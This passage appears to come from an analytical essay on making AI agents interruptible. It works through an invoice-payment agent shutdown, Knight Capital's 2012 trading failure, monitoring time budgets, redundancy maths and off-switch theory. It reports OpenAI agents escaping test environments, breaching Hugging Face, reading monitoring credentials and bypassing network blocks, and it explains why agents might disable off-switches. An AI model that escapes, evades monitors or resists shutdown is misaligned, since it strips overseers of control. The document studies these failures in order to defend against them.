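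Interruptibility is the principle that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Under this principle, the agent's developer builds the stop and override functions outside the agent's reasoning and provides a range of responses, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. The deployer decides when to use each response, according to how serious the problem is. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, is responsible for undoing the agent's effects there when necessary.

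This division is sensible, but it has two problems. A developer cannot build a stop for a scheduled job that the deployer adds a year later, so the deployer has to connect such additions to the shutdown controls. The word "reverse" is also too strong for effects outside the environment. A deployer can restore a changed file from a backup, but it needs the bank's help, and perhaps the recipient's, to get a payment back.

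### Stopping an invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. At 4 p.m., an accountant notices that the agent has approved invoices with forged bank details and decides to stop it. At that moment:

- Payment A, for £8,000, has reached the bank, and the bank has accepted it.
- Payment B, for £12,000, has the agent's approval and is waiting in a queue. A small program sends the contents of the queue to the bank every minute.
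- A nightly job pays all remaining approved invoices at 2 a.m. It is a simple script with its own key.
- A sub-agent, which runs on another provider's model, approves and pays invoices of up to £500.
- An access token lets the harness, the queue program and the sub-agent make payments through the company's payment gateway. It is valid for another 40 minutes.

There is also a monitoring program that restarts the harness whenever it stops responding.

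If the accountant has only the main model stopped, the agent makes no new decisions, but the queue program still sends payment B within a minute. The sub-agent also keeps paying small invoices, one every two minutes, so it can make 20 more payments in 40 minutes, worth up to £10,000. If the harness renews the token automatically, the sub-agent can continue longer. At 2 a.m., the nightly job pays whatever else the agent had approved.

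A better order is as follows:

1. Block this agent's payments at the payment gateway, including those from the queue, the sub-agent and the nightly job. The gateway should reject them rather than hold them, so that they don't go out when someone lifts the block.
2. Revoke the token and the nightly job's key, and prevent the harness from obtaining new ones. Check that the gateway refuses both.
3. Disable the nightly job and the monitoring program.
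4. Stop the sub-agent and cancel its tasks. Then stop the harness and the queue program, save a copy of the queue and remove payment B from it.
5. End the agent's access to the main model.
6. Ask the bank about both payments, using a login that the agent never had. Ask it to try to recover payment A.
7. Have someone who does not rely on the agent's own reports check for running processes, pending tasks and working credentials. This person should look at the bank's records again after 2 a.m.

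The accountant blocks the gateway first because payment B could go out within a minute. Once the block works, the remaining steps can take a little longer. If the accountant stopped the harness first, the monitoring program would restart it, and the queue program would send payment B in the meantime. The model can be stopped late because its output no longer leads to payments, but stopping it earlier does no harm if someone is free to do it.

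| | If only the main model stops | After all seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Payment A | The bank completes it | The bank has accepted it; recovery requested, outcome uncertain |
| Payment B | Reaches the bank within a minute | Cancelled before reaching the bank; invoice unpaid |
| Nightly job | Runs at 2 a.m. | Disabled, with its key revoked |
| Sub-agent | Pays invoices for 40 minutes or longer | Stopped, with its tasks cancelled |
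| Access token | Works for another 40 minutes | Refused by the gateway |

This outcome depends on all payments going through the gateway. If the agent can also log in to the bank's website, the accountant has to ask the bank to suspend that login as part of the first step.

Suppose instead that the queue program sends payment B to the bank a second before the block, and the connection fails before the bank replies. The company then cannot tell whether the bank has the payment. Zhu and Wang's procedure records this as a separate result, "indeterminate", and a timeout cannot change that result to a success. The accountant should record the payment as unknown and check with the bank. Nobody should send it again before the bank answers, because the supplier might be paid twice.

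A restart could cause the same problem. Khan found that resuming a paused run in LangGraph could repeat actions from before the pause. A harness with this fault might send payment A again, so the record that the bank has accepted the payment must survive the shutdown.

The shutdown also delays payments to honest suppliers, so the company needs staff who can pay urgent invoices by hand, using a login that the block does not affect.

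### Stopping only part of the work

Suppose the sales manager has separately authorized the sub-agent to handle travel expenses too. Stopping it completely would delay the expenses, but leaving it running would let it keep paying suspicious invoices.

*VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing delegated authority, treats permissions as a network. An arrow runs from each person or agent to every agent they have authorised. If *G* is the network and someone removes the arrow *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are

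reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

where reach means all the agents that an authorised path leads to, and the backslash means "without". In other words, they are the agents that had a path before and have none afterwards.

In the example, one path leads from the finance director through the invoice agent to the sub-agent, and another leads from the sales manager directly to the sub-agent. If the finance director withdraws permission from the invoice agent, that agent loses its only path, but the sub-agent keeps the one from the sales manager. The formula therefore selects only the invoice agent to be stopped. A cruder rule that stops everything below the invoice agent would also stop the sub-agent. A rule that covers only the deployer's own agents could miss a sub-agent at another company.

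Applying the formula may still leave invoices in the sub-agent's queue. Under Zhu and Wang's procedure, work that began under the withdrawn permission must end unless another current permission covers it. The sales manager's permission covers travel expenses but not invoices, so the invoice tasks have to stop. To separate the invoice tasks from the travel expense tasks, the company needs a record of who authorised each task, which agent passed it on, which credentials it uses and which outside services have received part of it.

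If these records are incomplete, as Lu acknowledges, a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated work. I would accept this in the wholesaler's case, since paying travel expenses late would do much less harm than making fraudulent payments. The choice would be harder if the shared sub-agent also ordered medicines for a hospital.

The provider of a hosted model has less information, because it can connect requests to an account or a key but not necessarily to a task. Unless the wholesaler gives each agent its own key, the provider may have to stop all of them to stop one. The provider also cannot select users by a characteristic it has not recorded, which is why Anthropic's June 2026 withdrawal affected everyone and not only foreign nationals. Recording more about each user would make narrower stops possible but would also create a larger store of personal data to protect.

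### Openly released weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can stop inference. A developer that publishes the weights loses that ability for every copy that others run.

The developer can still remove the model's download page and shut down its own service. But a copy on someone else's computer can run without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop it by closing an account or cutting a connection. The developer may not know who has copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires finding the user first. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

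California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". According to Perez, this covered training, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. Limiting the requirement to what the developer controls was realistic, but the law would not have provided a way to stop copies held by others.

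If the wholesaler ran an open model on its own server, it could stop inference without help from a provider, and the rest of the shutdown would be the same. Open weights make a system harder to stop when the person running the copy is unwilling to stop it or cannot be found. The remaining halt points then belong to others, such as the cloud company that rents out the server or the bank where the agent has an account. They can act without knowing which model is involved, much as Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion before anyone had traced it. But each can close only its own service, and the person running the copy can move it to another server or open an account elsewhere.

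## How fast and how reliably must the mechanism work?

The mechanism must stop the system before harm occurs, and it must work when someone needs it. Speed and reliability can conflict, because a check that prevents needless stops takes time.

### The time budget

In the process industries, engineers call the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the resulting harm the process safety time. Everything the mechanism does has to fit into it:

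detection + verification + decision + command + completion < time until harm

Verification means checking that the alarm is genuine. Completion lasts until the harmful effects have ended, which can be after the AI system stops.

Suppose that on a hot afternoon the AI system's pump setting will overheat the chemical store in 60 minutes. The alarm sounds after 10 minutes. The operator needs 10 minutes to compare the reading with a second thermometer and 5 to decide. Switching the pumps to full power takes 1 minute, and the store keeps warming for another 15. The total is 41 minutes, leaving 19 to spare. If the operator first has to reach a manager who calls back after half an hour, the total rises to 71 minutes and the store overheats, although no component has failed. A manager who usually answers within two minutes may take an hour at night, so designers should add up the slow times rather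 than the average ones.

Some harm accumulates, with no single deadline for stopping it. The organisation has to decide how large a loss *L* it can bear. If the loss grows at a rate *r*, the time available is *L*/*r*. A throttle reduces *r*, so capping a system at half its speed gives people twice as long to stop it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital mistakenly traded shares for about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

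The fault was in Knight's router, the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers. The new software reused a setting that still started the old function on the eighth server. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., that server kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped the function. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

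At $10 million a minute, a firm that could bear a $20 million loss would have had two minutes to complete all five steps. The rate is only an average, since the final loss also depended on share prices.

Knight had signs of the problem early enough to act on them. From 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop the router.

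The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately. Knight already had automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

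Instead, technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because the old function then started on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version puts a system in a controlled state only if someone knows how that version will behave.

Knight's staff could have stopped the trading by disconnecting the router, even without knowing which server was at fault, but the SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so. A simple rule could have compared the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it and cut the connection when the two diverged. A needless ten-minute disconnection would have cost Knight some business, while ten minutes of the fault cost about $100 million.

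### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong in their own systems. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company that could have stopped them at their source did not know for days that they were responsible. The main dates come from Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, and from OpenAI (2026) itself:

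- On July 11, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's production systems.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- On July 19, OpenAI identified an attack on one of its own internal systems and started to revoke the affected credentials.
- On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials as well, learned that it already had, and realised that the two attacks were the same incident.
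- On July 21, OpenAI published its first account.

Attribution therefore took nine days. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, but that was still long enough for serious damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

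A faster off-switch would have made little difference in July, when AI agents escaped from their test environment and later breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, which would have left enough time for even a slow stop procedure. But OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what had happened, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

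OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI wrote "could" rather than "should", and argues that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to its customers' traffic would have caught the agents.

Detection took even longer in another case. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data.

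### OpenAI's staged alerts

In August 2026, OpenAI set time limits for its response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft.

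OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Together, the two limits allow about an hour between detection and the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

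The false-alarm rule is valuable because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure. Knight's staff had no such rule and kept investigating. But OpenAI's rule relies on someone to carry out the pause. A stricter version would pause the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless someone had cancelled the alarm.

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot despite the network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes, half the time OpenAI allowed for detection, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had intended the run to stop by itself, but, in its words, it "did not stop automatically as expected". NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff ended it by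 hand about two and a half hours later, so most of the delay came after detection.

Verification also went wrong in related cases. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found that some assessments treated an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that its requests had not reached the outside, when they had.

In November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which shortens the last part of the budget. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job has its own identifier and sends it with each request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone has terminated the job, Control Room refuses its requests. The refusals can start up to 35 seconds after the stop order arrives, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce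 the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds do not include detection or the decision to stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. In the September case, Control Room alone would not have resolved the confusion. According to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, however, the monitoring system can also decide to stop a job and send the order itself, depending on how serious the problem is. Here is how long the September run would have lasted after the agent reached the chatbot, assuming the same 15 minutes for detection:

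| Who gives the stop order | Time until the model's output ends |
|---|---|
| Staff, as it happened | About 2.5 hours |
| Staff, after using the full 30 minutes for verification | About 46 minutes |
| The monitoring system, at the moment of the alert | About 16 minutes |

Even 35 seconds can be a long time, since Knight would have lost about $6 million in that time at its average rate. CIOL notes that a terminated job can also keep running without new output from the model, so a command the model has already issued may still take effect. It adds that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on false alarms.

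### The cost of false alarms

When real danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The last row of the table seems to support leaving out human verification, but whether that is wise depends on how many alarms are false.

Suppose 100 out of 1 million agent sessions are dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If every alarm stopped a session, fewer than 1 in 100 stops would be justified.

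If a more thorough second stage confirms 95% of the genuine alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 94 genuine alarms and 100 false ones remain. People can check 194 alarms much more easily than 10,000, and nearly half of the 194 are genuine. However, the second stage takes time and misses five more dangerous sessions. OpenAI's staged monitoring follows the same logic, although the company has not published comparable error rates.

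Another solution is to stop the system first and verify the alarm afterwards, so that verification doesn't delay the stop. This works well if the stop does little harm. Pausing a coding session because of a false alarm, for example, delays the work by only a few minutes. OpenAI describes a monitor of this kind for agents that work on long tasks. When the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

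Automatic protection can also have harmful side effects. During one disruption at OpenAI, a circuit breaker (software that halts an operation to protect a system) had paused part of the process that assigns computers to models. Other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, the queued changes all ran at once and took several models' computing capacity out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

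### Fail-safe defaults

A lift's brake is an example of a fail-safe design. Springs apply the brake and electricity holds it off, so a power cut stops the lift. If the brake needed electricity to apply it, a broken wire could disable it without anyone noticing.

Control Room applies this principle to software. If it breaks down or comes under attack, it blocks all model requests until it recovers, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian outlet The Insider. At launch, this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

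However, a fault in one central service can halt every research job at once. A laboratory can usually accept this because an experiment can wait a few hours, but a hospital that depends on a hosted model usually cannot. Raj notes that OpenAI runs its customer services on separate infrastructure, with other means of taking models offline.

A fail-safe design also needs a suitable state to fail into. If the reported explanation of the Baidu stoppage in Wuhan is correct, the cars blocked traffic because their mechanism worked as designed.

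### Heartbeats

A stop command cannot reach a system that has lost its connection to the controller. A heartbeat avoids this problem because the controller regularly sends a message that permits the system to continue, and a timer stops the system when the messages no longer arrive.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, disconnected gateways kept letting an agent's requests through after the researchers had revoked its access. If the gateways had needed a fresh permission every few seconds, they would have started refusing requests soon after losing the link.

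The designer has to choose how many missing heartbeats should trigger the stop. Suppose the controller sends one every 5 seconds, or 17,280 a day, and the network loses 1 in 1,000 at random. If one missing heartbeat stops the system, it will stop needlessly about 17 times a day. If the timer waits for three missing heartbeats in a row, the chance of losing any particular three is 1 in a billion, and a needless stop occurs less than once in a century. But the system can then continue for about 15 seconds after a real loss of contact instead of 5.

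Networks rarely lose messages at random. A restarting router may block all messages for 20 seconds, so all three heartbeats are lost together. The number of needless stops therefore depends mostly on how often the network is interrupted for more than 15 seconds, which an operator can measure before choosing the setting.

A heartbeat can also continue after the monitor has frozen if a separate program sends it. The monitor should therefore send the heartbeat itself, and only after completing a real check. The timer must be outside the AI system so that a fault in that system cannot disable it. Anyone who can block the heartbeat can stop the system, so the heartbeat also needs protection from misuse.

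### Redundancy and independence

Redundancy means having more than one channel, each a complete path from detecting a problem to stopping the system. In the wholesaler's case, one channel could block payments at the payment gateway, and another could cut off inference at the model provider. Either would prevent new fraudulent approvals from becoming payments, but only the gateway could hold back payments already in the queue.

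If either of two channels can stop a system, a necessary stop is missed only when both fail. But either can also stop the system needlessly, so there are about twice as many needless stops as with one channel. If both channels must signal a stop, needless stops become rare, but a fault in either channel prevents a necessary stop. Many process plants use three channels and stop when any two signal it, so one faulty channel can neither cause a stop nor prevent one.

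Mediafax reports that after the September incident, OpenAI added network blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm or raise an alarm.

These layers help only to the extent that they fail separately. Axios reports that in July OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including sensor credentials from its cybersecurity monitoring tool. The agents had thus gained access to part of the safeguards that were supposed to watch them.

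A dependency shared by two off-switches can fail without an attack. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a service that collected data about its computers to make them more reliable. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, the new service overloaded the software that manages groups of servers. Within four minutes, it had disabled that software in most of OpenAI's large clusters, and customers lost access to ChatGPT and other products. A similar overload would disable both of an operator's off-switches if both worked through the same management software.

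### How reliable is reliable enough?

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that people need no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Missed stops |
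|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | At most 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | At most 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | At most 1 in 10,000 |

A mechanism that operators use more often falls under a different scale, which counts dangerous failures per hour. That scale may apply to an AI company that terminates research jobs every week.

The probability for a single channel follows from how often hidden faults arise and how long they remain. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults per hour and *T* the number of hours between proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal hidden faults. Immediately after a test, the probability that the channel has a fault is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to λ*T* just before the next test. The average is half of that:

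probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives 0.00438, or about 0.44%. The channel would miss roughly 1 in 230 stops, which is within the range for SIL 2.

With two such channels, either of which can stop the system, the probability that both are faulty at time *t* after a test is (λ*t*)² if their faults are independent. Averaged over the test interval, this is (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.003%, which is in the range for SIL 4. Squaring the single-channel average of 0.44% gives only 0.002%, which is too low because the probability of a fault rises in both channels together until the next test.

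Full independence is unrealistic, so engineers often assume that a share β of the faults disables both channels at once. The probability then becomes:

((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

With β = 10%, the first term is about 0.002% and the second about 0.044%. The total is about 0.05%, almost all of it from shared faults. This is nearly 20 times the figure for independent channels and only in the range for SIL 3.

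The same method shows what voting between channels achieves:

| Arrangement | Missed stops if faults are independent | Missed stops if 10% of faults are shared | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.44% | 0.44% | Baseline |
| Two channels, either can stop | 0.003% | 0.05% | About twice as many |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.88% | 0.83% | Rare |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.008% | 0.05% | Rare |

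When channels share 10% of their faults, three channels miss almost exactly as many stops as two channels that can each act alone, but they cause far fewer needless stops. The third channel is therefore worth having if stops are expensive.

Testing more often can be a cheaper improvement than adding a second channel. A single channel tested monthly has a probability of failure of about 0.04%, slightly lower than that of two channels tested yearly when 10% of faults affect both. This assumes that each test finds every hidden fault, and a fault that occurs the day after a test still stays hidden until the next one.

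### Software errors and attackers

These formulas apply to random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks or a power supply that wears out. Engineers can estimate their rate from thousands of similar parts, and a fault in one relay doesn't make an identical relay stick at the same moment.

A software error is in every copy of a program from the start. It causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so running the same program on a second computer gives no protection against it. Knight's old function had been defective since 2005 but did no harm for seven years, because nothing started it. A failure rate estimated from those years would not have predicted the failure on August 1, 2012. When staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, the same defect became active on them too.

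The assumption that faults occur by chance fits attacks even less well. Attackers can choose the moment when the mechanism is needed, look for the part that all channels share and disable the alarm before doing anything that would set it off. The 10% share of common faults then no longer applies, because the attacker is trying to make all channels fail together.

IEC 61508 deals with software errors mainly through requirements, stricter at higher levels, for how developers specify, write, review and test the software. A mechanism therefore doesn't reach SIL 3 just because its calculated probability of failure falls in the right range. Using different software in the second channel, preferably written by a different team, makes a shared error less likely, but both teams may still work from the same mistaken specification.

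The calculation also leaves out people. Suppose a person has to confirm each alarm and dismisses 1 genuine alarm in 10. With the single channel above, the probability of a missed stop is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9956, or about 10.4%. Adding the second channel, with 10% shared faults, lowers it only to about 10.0%. A clear rule for doubtful alarms, or an automatic pause when nobody responds in time, would help the operator far more than a second set of hardware.

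## Can the mechanism rely on the AI system's cooperation?

A block at a payment gateway stops payments whether or not the AI system cooperates. Cooperation would still be useful, because a system that stops when told to could first finish a delicate step, save its work and list what is unfinished. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that all sides regard this evidence as highly limited.

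Theorists have studied the conditions under which a system would let people stop it. In their models, a system prefers one outcome to another if it reliably chooses actions that lead to the first, whether or not it has feelings. A system might resist being stopped even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't do this once it is off, so disabling its off-switch helps it complete the task.

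### Interruption during learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how interruptions can distort this learning. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot could learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

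Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an override that temporarily replaces the system's rule for choosing actions with another, such as "stand still". They call a system safely interruptible if it learns to act as if it would never be interrupted again, so that it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

Whether a learning method achieves this can depend on a single term. After each action, Q-learning, a standard method, moves its estimate of that action's value towards

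reward + γ × value of the best next action

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the next action the system actually takes. If a person shuts the robot down outside, Q-learning still credits the trip with the box that the robot could have carried, while Sarsa credits it with the shutdown. Sarsa therefore learns to stay indoors and Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by making it learn from an action drawn from its own rule instead of the forced one.

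The proof assumes that the reward function is correct, so it doesn't cover a system that causes harm because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. It also requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions would prevent this, so the system has to ignore some stop commands while it is learning. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions lets it ignore a command with probability 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times it has been in that situation. That is 1 command in 10 after 100 visits and 1 in 100 after 10,000, which is a high failure rate for a safety function. Once the system has finished learning, it no longer needs to ignore commands.

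Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Much of the reinforcement learning used on language models is policy search. The result also assumes that something can override the system, and only keeps the learning process from working against that override.

### The off-switch game

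Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask why a robot that could disable its off-switch would leave it alone. In their game, the robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Its choices are worth:

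- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a perfectly informed human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is best because the human knows something the robot doesn't and will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. This only works if the human's decision depends on the action's value. If the switch were triggered at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two choices.

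Humans also make mistakes. If the human errs with probability *e* in either direction, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

This falls below 4 when *e* exceeds 1/3, and the robot then does better by acting without permission. That can be the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

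The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. With the same payoffs but a different estimate of the risk, it changes as follows:

| Robot's estimate that the action is harmful | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

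A robot that estimates the risk at 1% will bypass anyone it expects to err in more than about 1 in 50 decisions, even if the true risk is 20%. An overconfident system therefore has the least incentive to defer, and people may badly need to stop it.

Making the robot very unsure of everything is no solution, because it then does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Asking also takes people's time. In the original example, if each question reduces utility by more than 4, the robot should not ask even a perfect human. The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, find out what the action is worth and then decide for itself.

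### When the system's model of its goal is wrong

The robot in the game is unsure what the human wants, but it is right about the possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

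A system with this error has no reason to obey a stop command. It expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the human wants, so nothing it could learn from the command would change its choice. In the harmful case, which occurs 5% of the time, the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the system, whatever orders she gives.

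Carey then considers a system that must shut down on command regardless of its own calculations. The human orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it does something else. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases when the system works correctly and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the benefit disappears if the system can take a route on which the command has no effect. Khan's gate for agents has the same weakness.

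Designers might instead try to make the system indifferent to shutdown by giving it exactly the same reward for stopping as it would have received for continuing. Carey shows that a trivial side benefit, such as another use for the button's parts, can upset this balance. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the balance as nearly impossible to achieve.

Designers can rely on the system to defer to humans only if they get its whole model of human values right, along with every approximation it uses. A forced shutdown requires only that one small module work correctly, and engineers can verify such a module. Carey writes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers meet the first requirement.

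### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the difficulty more generally in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025). According to Thorstad's summary, Thornley looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely.

Suppose the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent interferes and 90% if the agent tries to press it. If the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 0, the expected values of these choices are 5, 9 and 1, so it interferes. If it instead values shutdown at 12, they are 11, 10.2 and 11.8, so it tries to press the button. Unless the agent values both outcomes exactly equally, it has a reason to do one or the other.

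Thornley proves this under six assumptions. The agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available and aren't circular. It favours higher chances of better outcomes, treats equally good outcomes as interchangeable, and plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later. It also doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what follows.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises a further result, that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. It also relays Thornley's observation that an agent may give something up now in order to manipulate the button later.

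Thorstad doubts that such arguments support all the conclusions people have drawn from them. Some natural replies reject the sixth assumption. Thorstad also describes a dog that would like to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked, so its behaviour depends on the request as well as on what it would otherwise prefer. The theorems nevertheless matter for design, because they show that competence at a task doesn't bring a willingness to stop, so designers have to build that in.

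### Ranking the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the stop command priority over every other goal. Other rewards can outweigh a finite bonus for obedience. If obeying is worth 100 points and each task is worth 10, a system with 11 tasks left gains more by ignoring the command and earning 110. An infinite bonus creates another problem, because it gives all obedient options the same infinite value, so the system can't rank good work above bad.

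One solution is a lexicographic preference, in which the system first considers whether an option obeys the command to stop and uses the value of the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command, and the system can still choose the best way to do its work when nobody wants it to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks obedience and access to the off switch above the task.

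The proof describes a system that already has this ranking, but training may not produce it. If the training data record which outcome people preferred but not whether they had ordered a stop, the system learns whichever preference was more common and applies it every time. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ranking in, but leave the method to future work.

They also assume that the command is clear and that the surroundings can cope with the stop, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. They discuss a drawback of giving other rules strict priority. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive. Similarly, a system that puts stop commands first could keep checking whether one is on its way and never do its work.

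### Shutdown as the primary goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores making shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. The system would work as long as it could not reach its own off-switch, but would switch itself off if it became dangerously capable, much as a safety valve opens at a certain pressure.

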